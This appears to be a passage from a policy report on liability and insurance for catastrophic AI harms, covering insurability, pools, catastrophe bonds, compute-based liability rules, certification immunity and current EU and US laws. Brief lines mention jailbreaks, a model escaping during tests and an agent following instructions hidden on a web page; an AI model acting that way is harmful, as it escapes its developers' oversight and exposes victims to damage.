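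The table applies the criteria to an ordinary loss and a catastrophic one. In the first, a company's chatbot invents a fact, and a customer who relies on it loses money. In the second, a fault in a popular AI model causes losses at thousands of businesses that use it.

| Criterion | Chatbot invents a fact | Popular model fails |
|---|---|---|
| The loss happens by chance | Yes | Yes, because the businesses do not choose when the model fails |
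| Insurers can estimate its probability and size | Yes, at least roughly | Partly, because providers publish reports on past failures but there are few of them |
| Losses are independent of each other | Usually | No, because every business using the model is exposed at once |
| The maximum loss has a limit | Yes, under the contract or the policy | No clear limit, because the number of users is large and growing |
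| The premium is affordable | Yes, and several insurers offer cover | No, because a premium that covered the worst case would cost more than customers would pay |
| The policyholder does not cause the loss deliberately or through reduced care | Usually | Yes, because users do not control the provider |

Independent losses make an insurer's total bill predictable. Suppose 1,000 businesses each buy $1 million of cover, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a full loss in a given year. The insurer expects ten claims, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, it will receive 20 claims or fewer in more than 99.8 per cent of years, so $20 million is nearly always enough.

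If all 1,000 businesses depend on one model that has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, the insurer still pays $10 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. To be sure of paying, it needs $1 billion available every year. If investors want a 5 per cent return for risking that money, the insurer must collect $50 million a year for them on top of the $10 million for expected claims. The cover then costs six times as much, although the average loss is the same.

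Ordinary losses can add up to a catastrophic one when they happen at the same time. If a faulty update makes a popular model invent facts, thousands of chatbots built on it may do so on the same day. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, so an insurer with a thousand clients may have far fewer than a thousand independent risks. Their report advises insurers to exclude losses from failures at model providers for now, even though its purpose is to expand AI insurance.

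A disaster caused by one developer's model, such as an engineered epidemic, fails the criteria for a different reason. The insurer can limit its loss by capping its payment at $2 billion, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the disaster's probability, and the policy would leave nearly all of the harm uncovered.

### Market capacity and exclusions in 2026

The policies on sale cover far less than the losses that worry governments. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, told the Journal that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

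Trout's much higher estimate is that private insurers might, at the very most, bear a loss in the low tens of billions of dollars for one company. He puts the maximum at $20 billion, which is 400 times Munich Re's limit for AI. He bases the estimate on industries that insurers know well. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions, and a few companies hold several large policies. All American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of surplus to absorb losses of every kind, including hurricanes and car crashes.

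| Amount | What it describes | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Munich Re's highest limit for AI model errors | A spokesman for the seller |
| $50 million | AIUC's AI liability cover | Listed by Leung and colleagues, who relied on insurers' public materials |
| A few hundred million dollars | Catastrophe cover that insurers might offer under a mandate, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit | Trout, from conversations with insurers |
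| $500 million | The point beyond which he expects supply to fail | Trout, who works for a seller |
| $20 billion | The most that private insurers could cover for one company | Trout's estimate from other industries |
| Billions of dollars by 2030 | Possible limits for AI cover if the industry cooperates | Trout and colleagues, in a report led by a seller |
| Tens or hundreds of billions of dollars | Potential liabilities of the largest AI companies | Specialist AI insurers, quoted by Hindustan Times |

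Most of these figures come from companies that sell insurance or from their employees. Munich Re has no obvious reason to understate its own limit, so that figure is fairly trustworthy. The estimates of future capacity and of AI companies' liabilities deserve more caution, because sellers benefit if customers believe that they need more cover and that the industry will soon provide it.

In the registration statement for its planned share offering, quoted by the National Law Review, Anthropic also warns that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", can cover. The company adds that it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies have a legal incentive to list every serious risk in such documents, so the warning doesn't measure how much insurers can cover. Still, such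 a warning from a leading developer makes it hard to argue that insurance will cover the worst cases.

Insurers are also withdrawing some of the cover that businesses already have. Many older policies neither explicitly include nor exclude losses caused by AI, which is known as silent cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is covered this way. Courts tend to read unclear policies in the customer's favour, so a business with silent cover may well be paid, but not if the insurer adds an explicit exclusion.

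Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, which covers businesses against claims for injury and property damage. Insurers, including AIG and Chubb, can choose whether to use them. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a broader exclusion that applies to other kinds of policy, including cover for company directors.

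State insurance commissioners approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage, according to a report in The Information cited by CSIS, which describes the result as "regulating by withdrawal". Insurers will not necessarily use the approved exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they do, it will advise clients to look elsewhere. Marsh represents the buyers of insurance and has its own reasons to oppose exclusions.

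Even without AI exclusions, frontier developers have little insurance against catastrophe. Trout thinks their existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The new exclusions matter more to ordinary businesses that use AI. If a small company's chatbot or robot injures someone and its policy excludes AI, the company may be unable to pay the victim. The insurer also loses its reason to check how the company uses AI.

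The AI policies on sale also don't closely match the harms people have reported. In a companion study of 3,054 public incidents, Leung and colleagues found none involving model drift, in which a model gets worse as the world changes, although seven products cover it. Three products cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

### Pools, catastrophe bonds and government backstops

Spreading each loss among more companies can raise the limit, as in the mutual and the joint underwriting association that Trout proposes. In a reinsurance pool, insurers would keep selling their own policies but share the largest claims. Nuclear operators and their insurers already use similar arrangements.

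A mutual for frontier developers would have very few members. If five developers each bought $2 billion of cover and paid $200 million a year, the mutual would collect $1 billion in its first year, but a single full claim would be $2 billion. It would need reinsurance or the right to demand more money from its members. Trout accepts that pooling spreads such rare and enormous losses poorly. He values the mutual mainly because members who pay for one another's accidents have a reason to inspect one another and to fund safety research together. But all five might also prefer lenient standards, which could harm the public.

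A catastrophe bond raises money from investors outside the insurance industry. A separate account holds their money, and they earn interest, partly from premiums that the insurer pays. If a defined disaster happens before the bond matures, the insurer takes some or all of the money to pay claims. Otherwise, the investors get it back.

The usefulness of a catastrophe bond depends on how the contract defines the disaster. A hurricane bond can use measured wind speed, but AI has no accepted equivalent. If a bond paid out whenever a leading model was unavailable for 48 hours, it might pay for an outage that caused few insured losses, but pay nothing when a model that kept running caused many by giving dangerous advice. Leung and colleagues see this mismatch as the main obstacle and expect AI catastrophe bonds to appear only after insurers have collected much better incident data.

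A government backstop covers losses above the amount that private insurers can bear. The United States created one for terrorism. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Lenders often required this cover, so construction projects stalled until the government agreed to share future losses.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues fear something similar after an AI disaster. They suggest that $100 billion of direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. This is a worst-case scenario from a group led by an insurance company, but the terrorism insurance market shows that insurers can withdraw this way.

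A government backstop can draw on far more money than any mutual or bond, but it creates the greatest moral hazard. If the government pays for the worst losses and charges nothing, it subsidises the developers most likely to cause them. Leung and colleagues would make insurers and their clients bear a substantial share of each loss before the government pays. Trout would have the government charge each developer according to its risk, even for disasters that no private insurer would cover. This premium would work much like Galle's tax on risk, and to set it, officials would need the same risk estimates that insurers find hard to make.

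A flat charge would be easier to administer. The US oil spill fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so careful and careless companies pay the same rate. Trout thinks a fund like this makes sense only alongside strict safety regulation.

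## Four ways to connect the two layers

Most proposals that use both compute controls and liability law connect them, although a government could have a regulator check training runs above a compute threshold and leave liability law as it is. There are four ways to connect them. First, the amount of compute used to train a model can determine which liability rule its developer faces. Second, compliance with safety rules can change what an injured person has to prove. Third, a licence can depend on proof of insurance. Fourth, regulators, courts and insurers can keep their separate powers but share what they learn. Some of these connections work well together, but others undermine each other.

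### Compute selects the liability rule

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan of this kind. Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He wants to stop companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence that matches or exceeds that of human experts, and to steer them towards tools that people can control.

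Aguirre's *Appendixes* (2025) propose that nobody be allowed to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, or run one at more than 10^20 FLOP per second, until countries agree to raise these caps. The training cap limits how capable a system can become, and the running cap limits how fast it can work. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so the running cap equals about 100,000 of these chips at full speed.

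Below the caps, the law would treat building or operating a highly autonomous, general and capable system as an abnormally dangerous activity. Liability would be strict. It would also be joint and several, meaning a victim could collect the full damages from any one of the companies responsible. If a bankrupt business and a rich developer were both responsible for an attack on a hospital, the hospital could recover everything from the developer. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

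A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability through one of several safe harbours. The simplest covers models that use no more than 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP per second for running, a tenth of the respective caps. The developer only has to supply credible estimates of both numbers. Other safe harbours cover AI that is weaker than human experts at its intended tasks, has a narrow purpose, can do little without direct human involvement, or poses a negligible risk. For these, the developer must prepare a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough), and an agency or accredited auditor must approve it.

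The plan also requires approval before training or release, depending on how many of the three properties a system has. The following models are hypothetical, and the first two run well below the speed limit for the safe harbour.

| Imagined model | Compute that counts | Approval needed | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert-level protein design model with one narrow purpose and little autonomy | 10^24 FLOP | None for training, and possibly a safety case before release | Fault-based |
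| A general agent that does expert work unsupervised. Its own training took 2×10^25 FLOP, but it learned from the answers of a model trained with 3×10^26 | 3.2×10^26 FLOP | A safety plan before training and a safety case before release | Strict, joint and several |
| A similar agent trained from scratch | 2×10^27 FLOP | Prohibited | No lawful system to which the rule could apply |

A model distilled from a larger one could qualify for the compute safe harbour if regulators counted only its own training run. This plan closes that loophole by also counting the compute used to train the larger model. Regulators therefore need to know which model that was. A developer that secretly copied a competitor's model would be unlikely to report it, and might not know how much compute the competitor had used.

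This design is attractive because liability still influences developers below the cap. A company that wants to avoid strict liability can make its agent ask for human approval more often, or restrict it to one kind of task. The cap rules out systems that Aguirre considers too dangerous to build at all, so courts do not have to put a value on the harm those systems might do.

However, the protein model is in the lowest liability category even if it could help someone design a pathogen. A national authority might demand a safety case before release, but if it didn't, victims would have to prove the developer was careless and then collect from a company that may have very little money. The *Appendixes* list no insurance requirement.

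The compute safe harbour also applies regardless of what a model can do. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a system that needs 10^27 FLOP today will need only 10^26 in about 25 months, which would move the same abilities from the cap to the safe harbour. Under the plan, an international agency could lower the cap, but the safe harbour would have to fall too because it must stay at least ten times lower than the cap. This would gradually bring smaller developers under strict liability, including many that could not pay.

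A sharp line would also give developers a strong reason to stay below it. Suppose a general agent developed with reasonable care still has a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 billion of harm. Its developer would expect to pay $20 million if the agent were just above the line and nothing if it were just below, although the danger would be almost the same. Developers could stay below the line by making systems less capable or by finding kinds of computation that regulators do not count.

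### Compliance changes the lawsuit

A legislature can decide how much compliance with safety rules affects a negligence lawsuit. In the earlier example, a criminal used a model to destroy a hospital group's records. Suppose the developer had followed every applicable standard.

| Effect of compliance | What the hospitals face in court |
|---|---|
| Full immunity | The court dismisses the claim once the developer proves that it complied |
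| Rebuttable presumption of care | The court assumes that the developer was careful unless the hospitals prove otherwise |
| Evidence only | The jury considers compliance along with everything else |
| No effect | The jury considers the precautions themselves, and gives the developer no credit for having met a standard |

The presumption may change less than it appears, because claimants in a negligence case already have to prove carelessness. It makes a large difference only if the law also demands stronger proof than usual.

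American courts normally treat compliance with a law as evidence, and they can treat compliance with a voluntary standard the same way. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but the court still found the owner at fault because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. An AI developer therefore cannot rely on having done what its competitors do, and a voluntary standard can help show what it should have done.

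Trout and colleagues expect that certification will almost never be decisive under this default rule. They think American courts will pay more attention to the AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) than to the international standard ISO 42001. Courts have favoured NIST's cybersecurity framework, apparently because it is free and comes from the government. The records a company keeps for certification may help it in court more than the certificate does.

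Ball proposes much stronger protection. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards, certify developers that chose to join, and audit each of them once a year. A certified developer would be immune from all tort claims over harm caused by users who misused its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The hospitals could no longer win by proving ordinary carelessness.

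The immunity would not cover claims under statutes such as consumer protection law, or harm from a model that escaped during the developer's own tests. Ball also suggests weaker versions. For example, immunity could stop at $500 million of property damage, above which the developer could get a rebuttable presumption or no protection at all. He recognises that someone would then have to estimate the damage before the lawsuit that normally establishes it.

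Ball mainly argues that AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone network. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company just because the criminal called them on its network. He also points out that claimants tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up, used models made by Alibaba and Anthropic. If it caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest defendant to sue, whatever its share of the blame. By common estimates, only about half the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims. The rest goes to lawyers and other costs.

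The comparison with telephones is only partly convincing. A phone company does not choose what callers say, but an AI developer trains its model to answer some requests and refuse others. Ball himself lists resisting jailbreaks among the tasks for which only a frontier developer can take primary responsibility. He also acknowledges that governments heavily regulate many of the protected industries, so his argument depends on the private bodies being strict.

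The proposal includes a safeguard against lenient certifiers. If the commission finds that a private certifier ignored violations, it can revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer certified by that body loses its immunity. This gives careful developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are only five to ten American frontier developers, so one revocation could remove immunity from half of them. The commission might hesitate to use a penalty that also harms companies that did nothing wrong.

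Ball would use his certificates, rather than compute controls, as the advance layer. He thinks restricting computing power within the American economy makes no sense, and that making chips report what they are computing would create a security weakness or a means of government surveillance.

### When courts punish careful companies

*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) makes an economic case for reducing the liability of companies that comply. Courts make mistakes, so a careful company may expect to lose some lawsuits that it should win, and decide not to offer its product at all. If the product benefits people who never pay the company, society then loses more than the company does.

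In one model, only unsafe companies need to take an extra precaution. A court can tell whether a company took the precaution but may be wrong about whether it needed to. A regulator that classifies companies in advance can reduce the damages that safe companies face.

Suppose each developer's product is worth $150 million to society, but some developers would earn as little as $2 million from it. An accident costs $2 billion. An unsafe developer has a 10 per cent chance of causing one, or 1 per cent if it spends $50 million on precautions. A safe developer has a 5 per cent chance whatever it spends. Courts mistake one kind of developer for the other 20 per cent of the time.

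To make unsafe developers take precautions, courts must set damages of at least $625 million. An unsafe developer without precautions then expects to pay 10 per cent × 80 per cent × $625 million, or $50 million, which equals the cost of the precautions. But a safe developer expects to pay 5 per cent × 20 per cent × $625 million, or $6.25 million. If it would earn less than that, it stays out of the market, and society loses a product worth $150 million with an expected harm of $100 million.

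Now suppose a regulator certifies developers it believes are safe, but sometimes makes mistakes, and courts reduce damages for certified developers to $200 million. Safe developers expect to pay $2 million, so they all stay in the market. An unsafe developer certified by mistake expects to pay $16 million, which is too little to make it take precautions, but it will leave the market if it would earn less than that. Its exit would benefit society because its product would cause $200 million of expected harm and provide only $150 million of benefit. With full immunity, the developer would have kept the product on the market.

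If each product were worth $300 million, society would want the unsafe developer to operate even if it took no precautions, and full immunity would be better than reduced damages. In general, if the regulator is accurate enough for certification to be useful, full immunity makes sense only when the activity is worth having even from negligent companies. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think this might be true of vaccines but not of aircraft maintenance, and that full immunity should be rare.

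The test gives no clear answer for AI. A 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion disaster is $10 billion of expected harm, and a leading general-purpose model might be worth more than that to society. But nobody can estimate the probability reliably, and the theoretical model behind the test leaves out companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. It also assumes that developers collect less than the full benefit of their work. If each release also makes competitors hurry, developers may harm society in ways other than accidents, and the argument for encouraging more activity weakens or reverses.

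The regulator's expertise also matters, because in this model regulation alone does no better than courts alone when both make the same mistakes. If a certifying body understood AI no better than a jury, its certificate would be a poor reason to protect a developer.

### How a defence becomes a shield

A compliance defence is most dangerous when the standard is out of date. Suppose certification requires developers to test their models against a list of known jailbreaks. Six months later, researchers publish a new jailbreak that a developer could block with a $5 million filter, preventing $50 million of expected harm. A court applying ordinary negligence law would compare the two figures and probably find the developer careless for not installing the filter.

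With full immunity, the court never makes this comparison. The developer passed the required tests, so it can leave out the filter without increasing its expected damages. The defence then protects conduct that is now widely known to be careless. Developers also have a reason to lobby against updating the list, because each update would cost them money. A rebuttable presumption is less risky because the hospitals can show the court what researchers had discovered since the tests.

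AI standards are particularly likely to go out of date. Trout and colleagues report that the revision cycle is several years for NIST's AI framework and probably about five years for ISO 42001. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. Of the four standards the paper compares, only AIUC-1 is updated quarterly, and it belongs to the lead author's employer. Frequent updates also burden developers, who must keep adjusting to new requirements.

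Ball's exception for gross negligence would help in the clearest cases, such as when a developer knew about the jailbreak and did nothing for months, but not when the developer was merely slow. Competition between certifiers might produce faster updates, but it might also reward whichever certifier imposes the fewest requirements.

### Insurance as a condition of a licence

A regulator can require a developer to show proof of insurance before licensing it to train or release a model. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes liability and insurance rules that could support such a licence, although he describes a general insurance mandate. The rules would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. A statute could define these by the size of the loss, the technical failure involved, the type of threat (such as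 biological weapons) or what was damaged (such as a power grid).

For these events, the developer's liability would be strict, exclusive and limited. Strict liability means that courts would not have to decide whether the developer had been careful. Exclusive liability means that victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, the cloud provider or the business using the model. Limited liability means that the law would cap what the developer could owe.

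Trout borrowed this combination from nuclear power and supports it largely because it would make the risk insurable. If victims could sue ten companies over the same disaster, insurers might have to pay on ten policies. Under exclusive liability they would pay on only one, so they could offer a higher limit. Trout also thinks developers are best placed to prevent these disasters, especially as AI systems become more autonomous and the businesses using them have less influence over what the systems do.

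A developer can never pay more than it has, so a liability limit above that amount need not encourage carelessness. Trout would therefore set the limit well above what developers could pay and require insurance. He doubts that a limit much higher than $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly reduce their activity.

He does not expect insurance to replace regulation, but regulators could later turn what insurers learned about preventing disasters into rules.

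Under exclusive liability, a business that used a powerful model recklessly would owe its victims nothing if the result counted as a Critical AI Occurrence. Lawyers would also dispute what counts as one. If the threshold were $1 billion, a business responsible for $900 million of damage would argue that the real figure was above the threshold, and the developer would argue that it was below.

### Setting the required sum

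Before setting the amount of cover, the regulator has to decide whether the insurance is meant to make the developer careful or to compensate every victim. In the earlier example, a developer with $2 billion of assets would spend $50 million to remove a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm only if its assets and cover together exceeded $5 billion, so the regulator would need to require just over $3 billion of cover. To compensate every victim in full, it would need to require $8 billion.

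Next, the regulator must find out whether anyone will sell that much cover, and at what price. A legal cap on liability would meet one of Leung and colleagues' criteria for insurability, a limit on the maximum loss, but the premium may still be too high. Trout's 2025 paper puts the yearly price at 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit, so $3 billion of cover would cost $180 million to $300 million a year.

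The regulator then has to check that the insurer charges less if the developer takes the precaution. In this example, the precaution already saves the developer $20 million in expected losses on its own $2 billion. The insurer must therefore offer a discount of more than $30 million, or the developer will skip the precaution and pay the full premium.

If private insurers cannot supply $3 billion of cover, the regulator can accept less, which leaves the developer with too little reason to take care, or insist on the full sum, which amounts to a ban. Alternatively, the government can provide the missing cover. The gap at the top of Trout's 2024 plan is far larger. Trout thinks private insurers could provide at most $20 billion of cover to one company. A developer with that much cover and $20 billion of assets could pay only a fifth of a $200 billion judgment.

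*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a government programme for the AI risks that private insurers cannot cover. Any developer whose model exceeds a threshold of effective compute must join. Effective compute is FLOP multiplied by an estimate of algorithmic efficiency. The developer pays a fee for each training run, and the government takes on the liability. Unlike a fixed FLOP threshold, this one would capture more models as algorithms improved.

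The fee should reflect the risk. To estimate that risk, the government would survey experts each year, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. Those whose answers are more common than the group predicted receive a reward. For example, if respondents expected 15 per cent of the group to choose a high estimate of the risk but 30 per cent did, everyone who chose it would be paid extra. In theory, people then do best by answering honestly, provided they expect most others to be honest too.

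Developers would still want lower fees, so they might understate the danger. Trout would ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee, fine companies that coordinated their answers, and make sure most respondents were independent. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The survey may also measure the wrong thing. Trout criticises the old American nuclear programme for basing fees on each plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to take care once they had chosen the plant's size. But his sample survey question concerns how likely a disaster is for a model with a given amount of compute. A fee based only on the answer would reward a developer for training a smaller model but not for making a large one safer. The survey would also have to cover each developer's precautions.

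Some of the money would pay for safety research through a matching formula that rewards projects with several supporters. Under the standard formula, if four developers gave $1 million each to a project, the government would raise the total to $16 million, but a single developer that gave $4 million would receive no matching funds. This gives each company less reason to wait for its competitors to pay. No fee could enable the government to compensate for human extinction, and Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof against that too.

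### Sharing information

Regulators, courts and insurers can also help each other without changing any liability rule. The hospitals in the earlier example need to show which model wrote the worm, who developed that model and which safeguard failed. A cloud provider's records could show which model a customer was running at the time. A register of training runs, such as the one Aguirre would require above 10^25 FLOP, could link that model to its developer and to any larger model it had learned from.

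These records show who used the computing power but not what the criminal typed or how the model responded. The hospitals need the developer's logs for that. Trout and colleagues want safety standards to require these logs, along with records of test results and near misses. To find out whose product failed, an investigator could then repeat the criminal's request on the underlying model, without the software another company built around it. Some evidence will still be missing. For example, an agent may have followed instructions hidden on a web page that has since changed.

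Kierans and colleagues argue that regulators can check a developer's safety documents, courts can use the same documents to judge whether the developer was careful, and a careful developer can use them to defend itself.

Insurers need this information to charge careless developers more. In the earlier example, accurate premiums were $10 million for careful developers and $30 million for careless ones, but the insurer could not tell them apart, so developers had no reason to spend $8 million on care. Suppose that logs and incident reports let the insurer classify developers correctly 90 per cent of the time, and that it still assumes half its customers are careful. It charges $12 million to those that look careful and $28 million to the rest. Taking care then lowers a developer's average premium from $26.4 million to $13.6 million, which saves $12.8 million, more than the $8 million cost of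 care. In this example, the insurer must classify developers correctly at least 82 per cent of the time for the saving to cover that cost.

Regulators can also use claims to find where a standard is wrong. If certified developers keep causing the same kind of accident, the required tests are probably missing something. American anaesthetists have used insurers' records of malpractice claims to find new safety measures, and Trout and colleagues report that premiums fell as a result. Claims have an advantage over voluntary reports because an injured person has a reason to bring a claim even if the company would rather keep the accident secret.

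However, the information often reaches too few people or arrives too late. Companies settle many lawsuits privately. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but insurers will not see much of that data. Insurers have often kept claims data secret to gain an advantage over competitors, although American antitrust law allows them to pool it. A claim can take more than a year to affect premiums or standards, by which time developers may have replaced the model involved. Companies may also avoid recording facts that could help someone sue them, so Trout and colleagues want governments to require reporting of severe incidents.

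### Combining the designs

Some of these designs could be combined in one law. Aguirre's compute threshold could determine who has to buy insurance, and incident reports would be useful under any of the liability rules. But full immunity conflicts with compulsory liability insurance. If certified developers owe nothing for most misuse of their models, their insurers have no reason to check whether those models are easy to misuse. Trout and colleagues warn against replacing liability insurance with blanket immunity for certified companies. Trout's exclusive liability, which lets victims sue only the developer, also conflicts with Aguirre's joint and several liability, which lets them collect from any company responsible.

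| Design | Who decides | What triggers it | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute selects the liability rule (Aguirre) | Legislators set the caps, and an agency or accredited auditor reviews claims to a safe harbour | A highly autonomous, general and capable system that qualifies for no safe harbour | Dangerous small models whose developers were careful or cannot pay, and damages above a developer's assets |
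| Compliance changes liability (Ball) | Private certifiers under a government commission, with courts deciding whether an exception applies | A certified developer faces a claim over misuse by a user | Harm from ordinary carelessness, including failure to respond to dangers newer than the standard |
| Insurance is a condition of a licence (based on Trout) | A regulator sets the sum, and insurers decide whom to cover and at what price | A developer wants to train or release a covered model | Losses above the developer's assets and cover, unless the government pays, and harm from models outside the mandate |
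| Information passes between the layers | Regulators, courts and insurers, each within their existing powers | A large training run, an incident or a claim | Harm that nobody detects or reports, models on unmonitored hardware, and victims of developers that cannot pay |

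## How current laws and bills combine the layers

Legislators have so far built few of these connections. AI laws and bills differ in what triggers their duties, what developers must do before harm and who pays afterwards, but they hardly differ on insurance. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the most detailed bill in Congress would all let a developer operate without insurance.

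Some laws and bills link safety rules to liability, so that breaking a rule affects the victim's lawsuit. Others add safety rules without changing liability law. A few strengthen one in exchange for weakening the other.

### The European Union

Under the AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once a general-purpose model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Unless the developer persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, it must test the model by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, so it can cover small models with dangerous abilities.

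If a developer breaks these rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €60 billion could owe €1.8 billion. The Commission can impose the fine even if no one was hurt, and victims receive none of it.

Victims have to sue under other laws. The revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

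Suppose the worm in the earlier example also disables hospital equipment, and a patient dies. The developer had skipped a safety test that the law required. The patient's family could use that breach as follows:

1. The family shows that the developer broke a mandatory product safety requirement.
2. If the requirement was meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court presumes that the model was defective. The developer can try to prove otherwise.
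3. The family must still link the defect to the death. The court presumes this link too if the death is typical of what such a defect causes.

The criminal's part in the attack does not reduce what a developer owes for a defective product. Complying with the law does not protect the developer either, unless compliance itself made the product defective. The safety rule therefore sets a minimum standard, as in the American doctrines that D'Antoni and Tabbach defend.

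It is unsettled how many of the AI Act's duties count as product safety requirements in this sense. A duty to test a model for dangerous behaviour looks like one, but a duty to report incidents to EU regulators is harder to classify that way, because a late report does not make the model itself less safe.

The hospitals cannot claim under the directive, because only individuals can. A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence could be important for models whose abilities surprise their developers.

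The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped the hospitals. It covered fault-based claims, including those by businesses. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a breach of a safety duty had led to the harmful output. The Commission decided to withdraw it in 2025, and Tech Policy Press reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision. The hospitals would now have to rely on national fault rules, which vary by country.

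The withdrawal also ended the EU's main discussion of compulsory AI insurance. In 2020 the Parliament had asked for strict liability and mandatory insurance for operators of high-risk AI. The Commission's proposal postponed that question to a review five years after the directive would have taken effect, and the withdrawal cancelled that review.

### California's change of course

California's bill SB 1047 came closer to combining compute controls with liability than any law the state has passed since. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure. The bill also required them to write a safety protocol, hire auditors and be able to shut the model down. Companies that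 ran large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model.

If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, the state attorney general could sue for damages and a penalty. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used for training, or $10 million for a $100 million run. In judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the court would consider the quality of the safety protocol, which the regulator would already have used before the harm, and how closely the developer had followed it, but neither factor would decide the case.

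Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that a law based on size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff describe the shift from liability to transparency as deliberate. They quote state senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both bills and called SB 1047 "more of a liability-focused bill" and SB 53 more focused on transparency.

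SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, even if the incident kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. A $1 million penalty is 0.1 per cent of a $1 billion loss. The cap applies only to the state's penalty, so injured people can still sue for their full loss under ordinary tort law, though they face the usual difficulties of such claims.

Schwarcz and Wolff approve of the change because incident reports could supply the data that cyber insurers never had. That is a good reason to require reports, but not to drop the attorney general's claim for damages, since SB 1047 could have had both. SB 53 does help victims in one way, because a developer that ignores its own published framework breaks the law, and a jury can see from the framework which precautions the developer thought necessary.

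SB 813, another California bill, originally offered AI developers reduced liability in exchange for oversight. Early versions would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury and property damage, much as Ball proposes. Newsom signed the bill in September 2026. If the amendments removed that protection, a certificate is only evidence that the developer took care.

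### Other states

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the effective date as 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 the act's main duties have not yet begun. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill groups the RAISE Act with SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 as "closely related" safety statutes.

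Utah nearly joined them with HB 286, which would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. It would have let whistleblowers sue, which is different from letting victims sue for damages.

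Like SB 53, New York's act does not give victims a new legal claim. It supplements existing tort law with rules that apply before harm occurs. Any connection between those rules and tort law depends on how courts use the documents that developers must produce.

### Federal bills that act before harm

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and gives larger companies more duties.

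| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any amount | A public report on each new model, and notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
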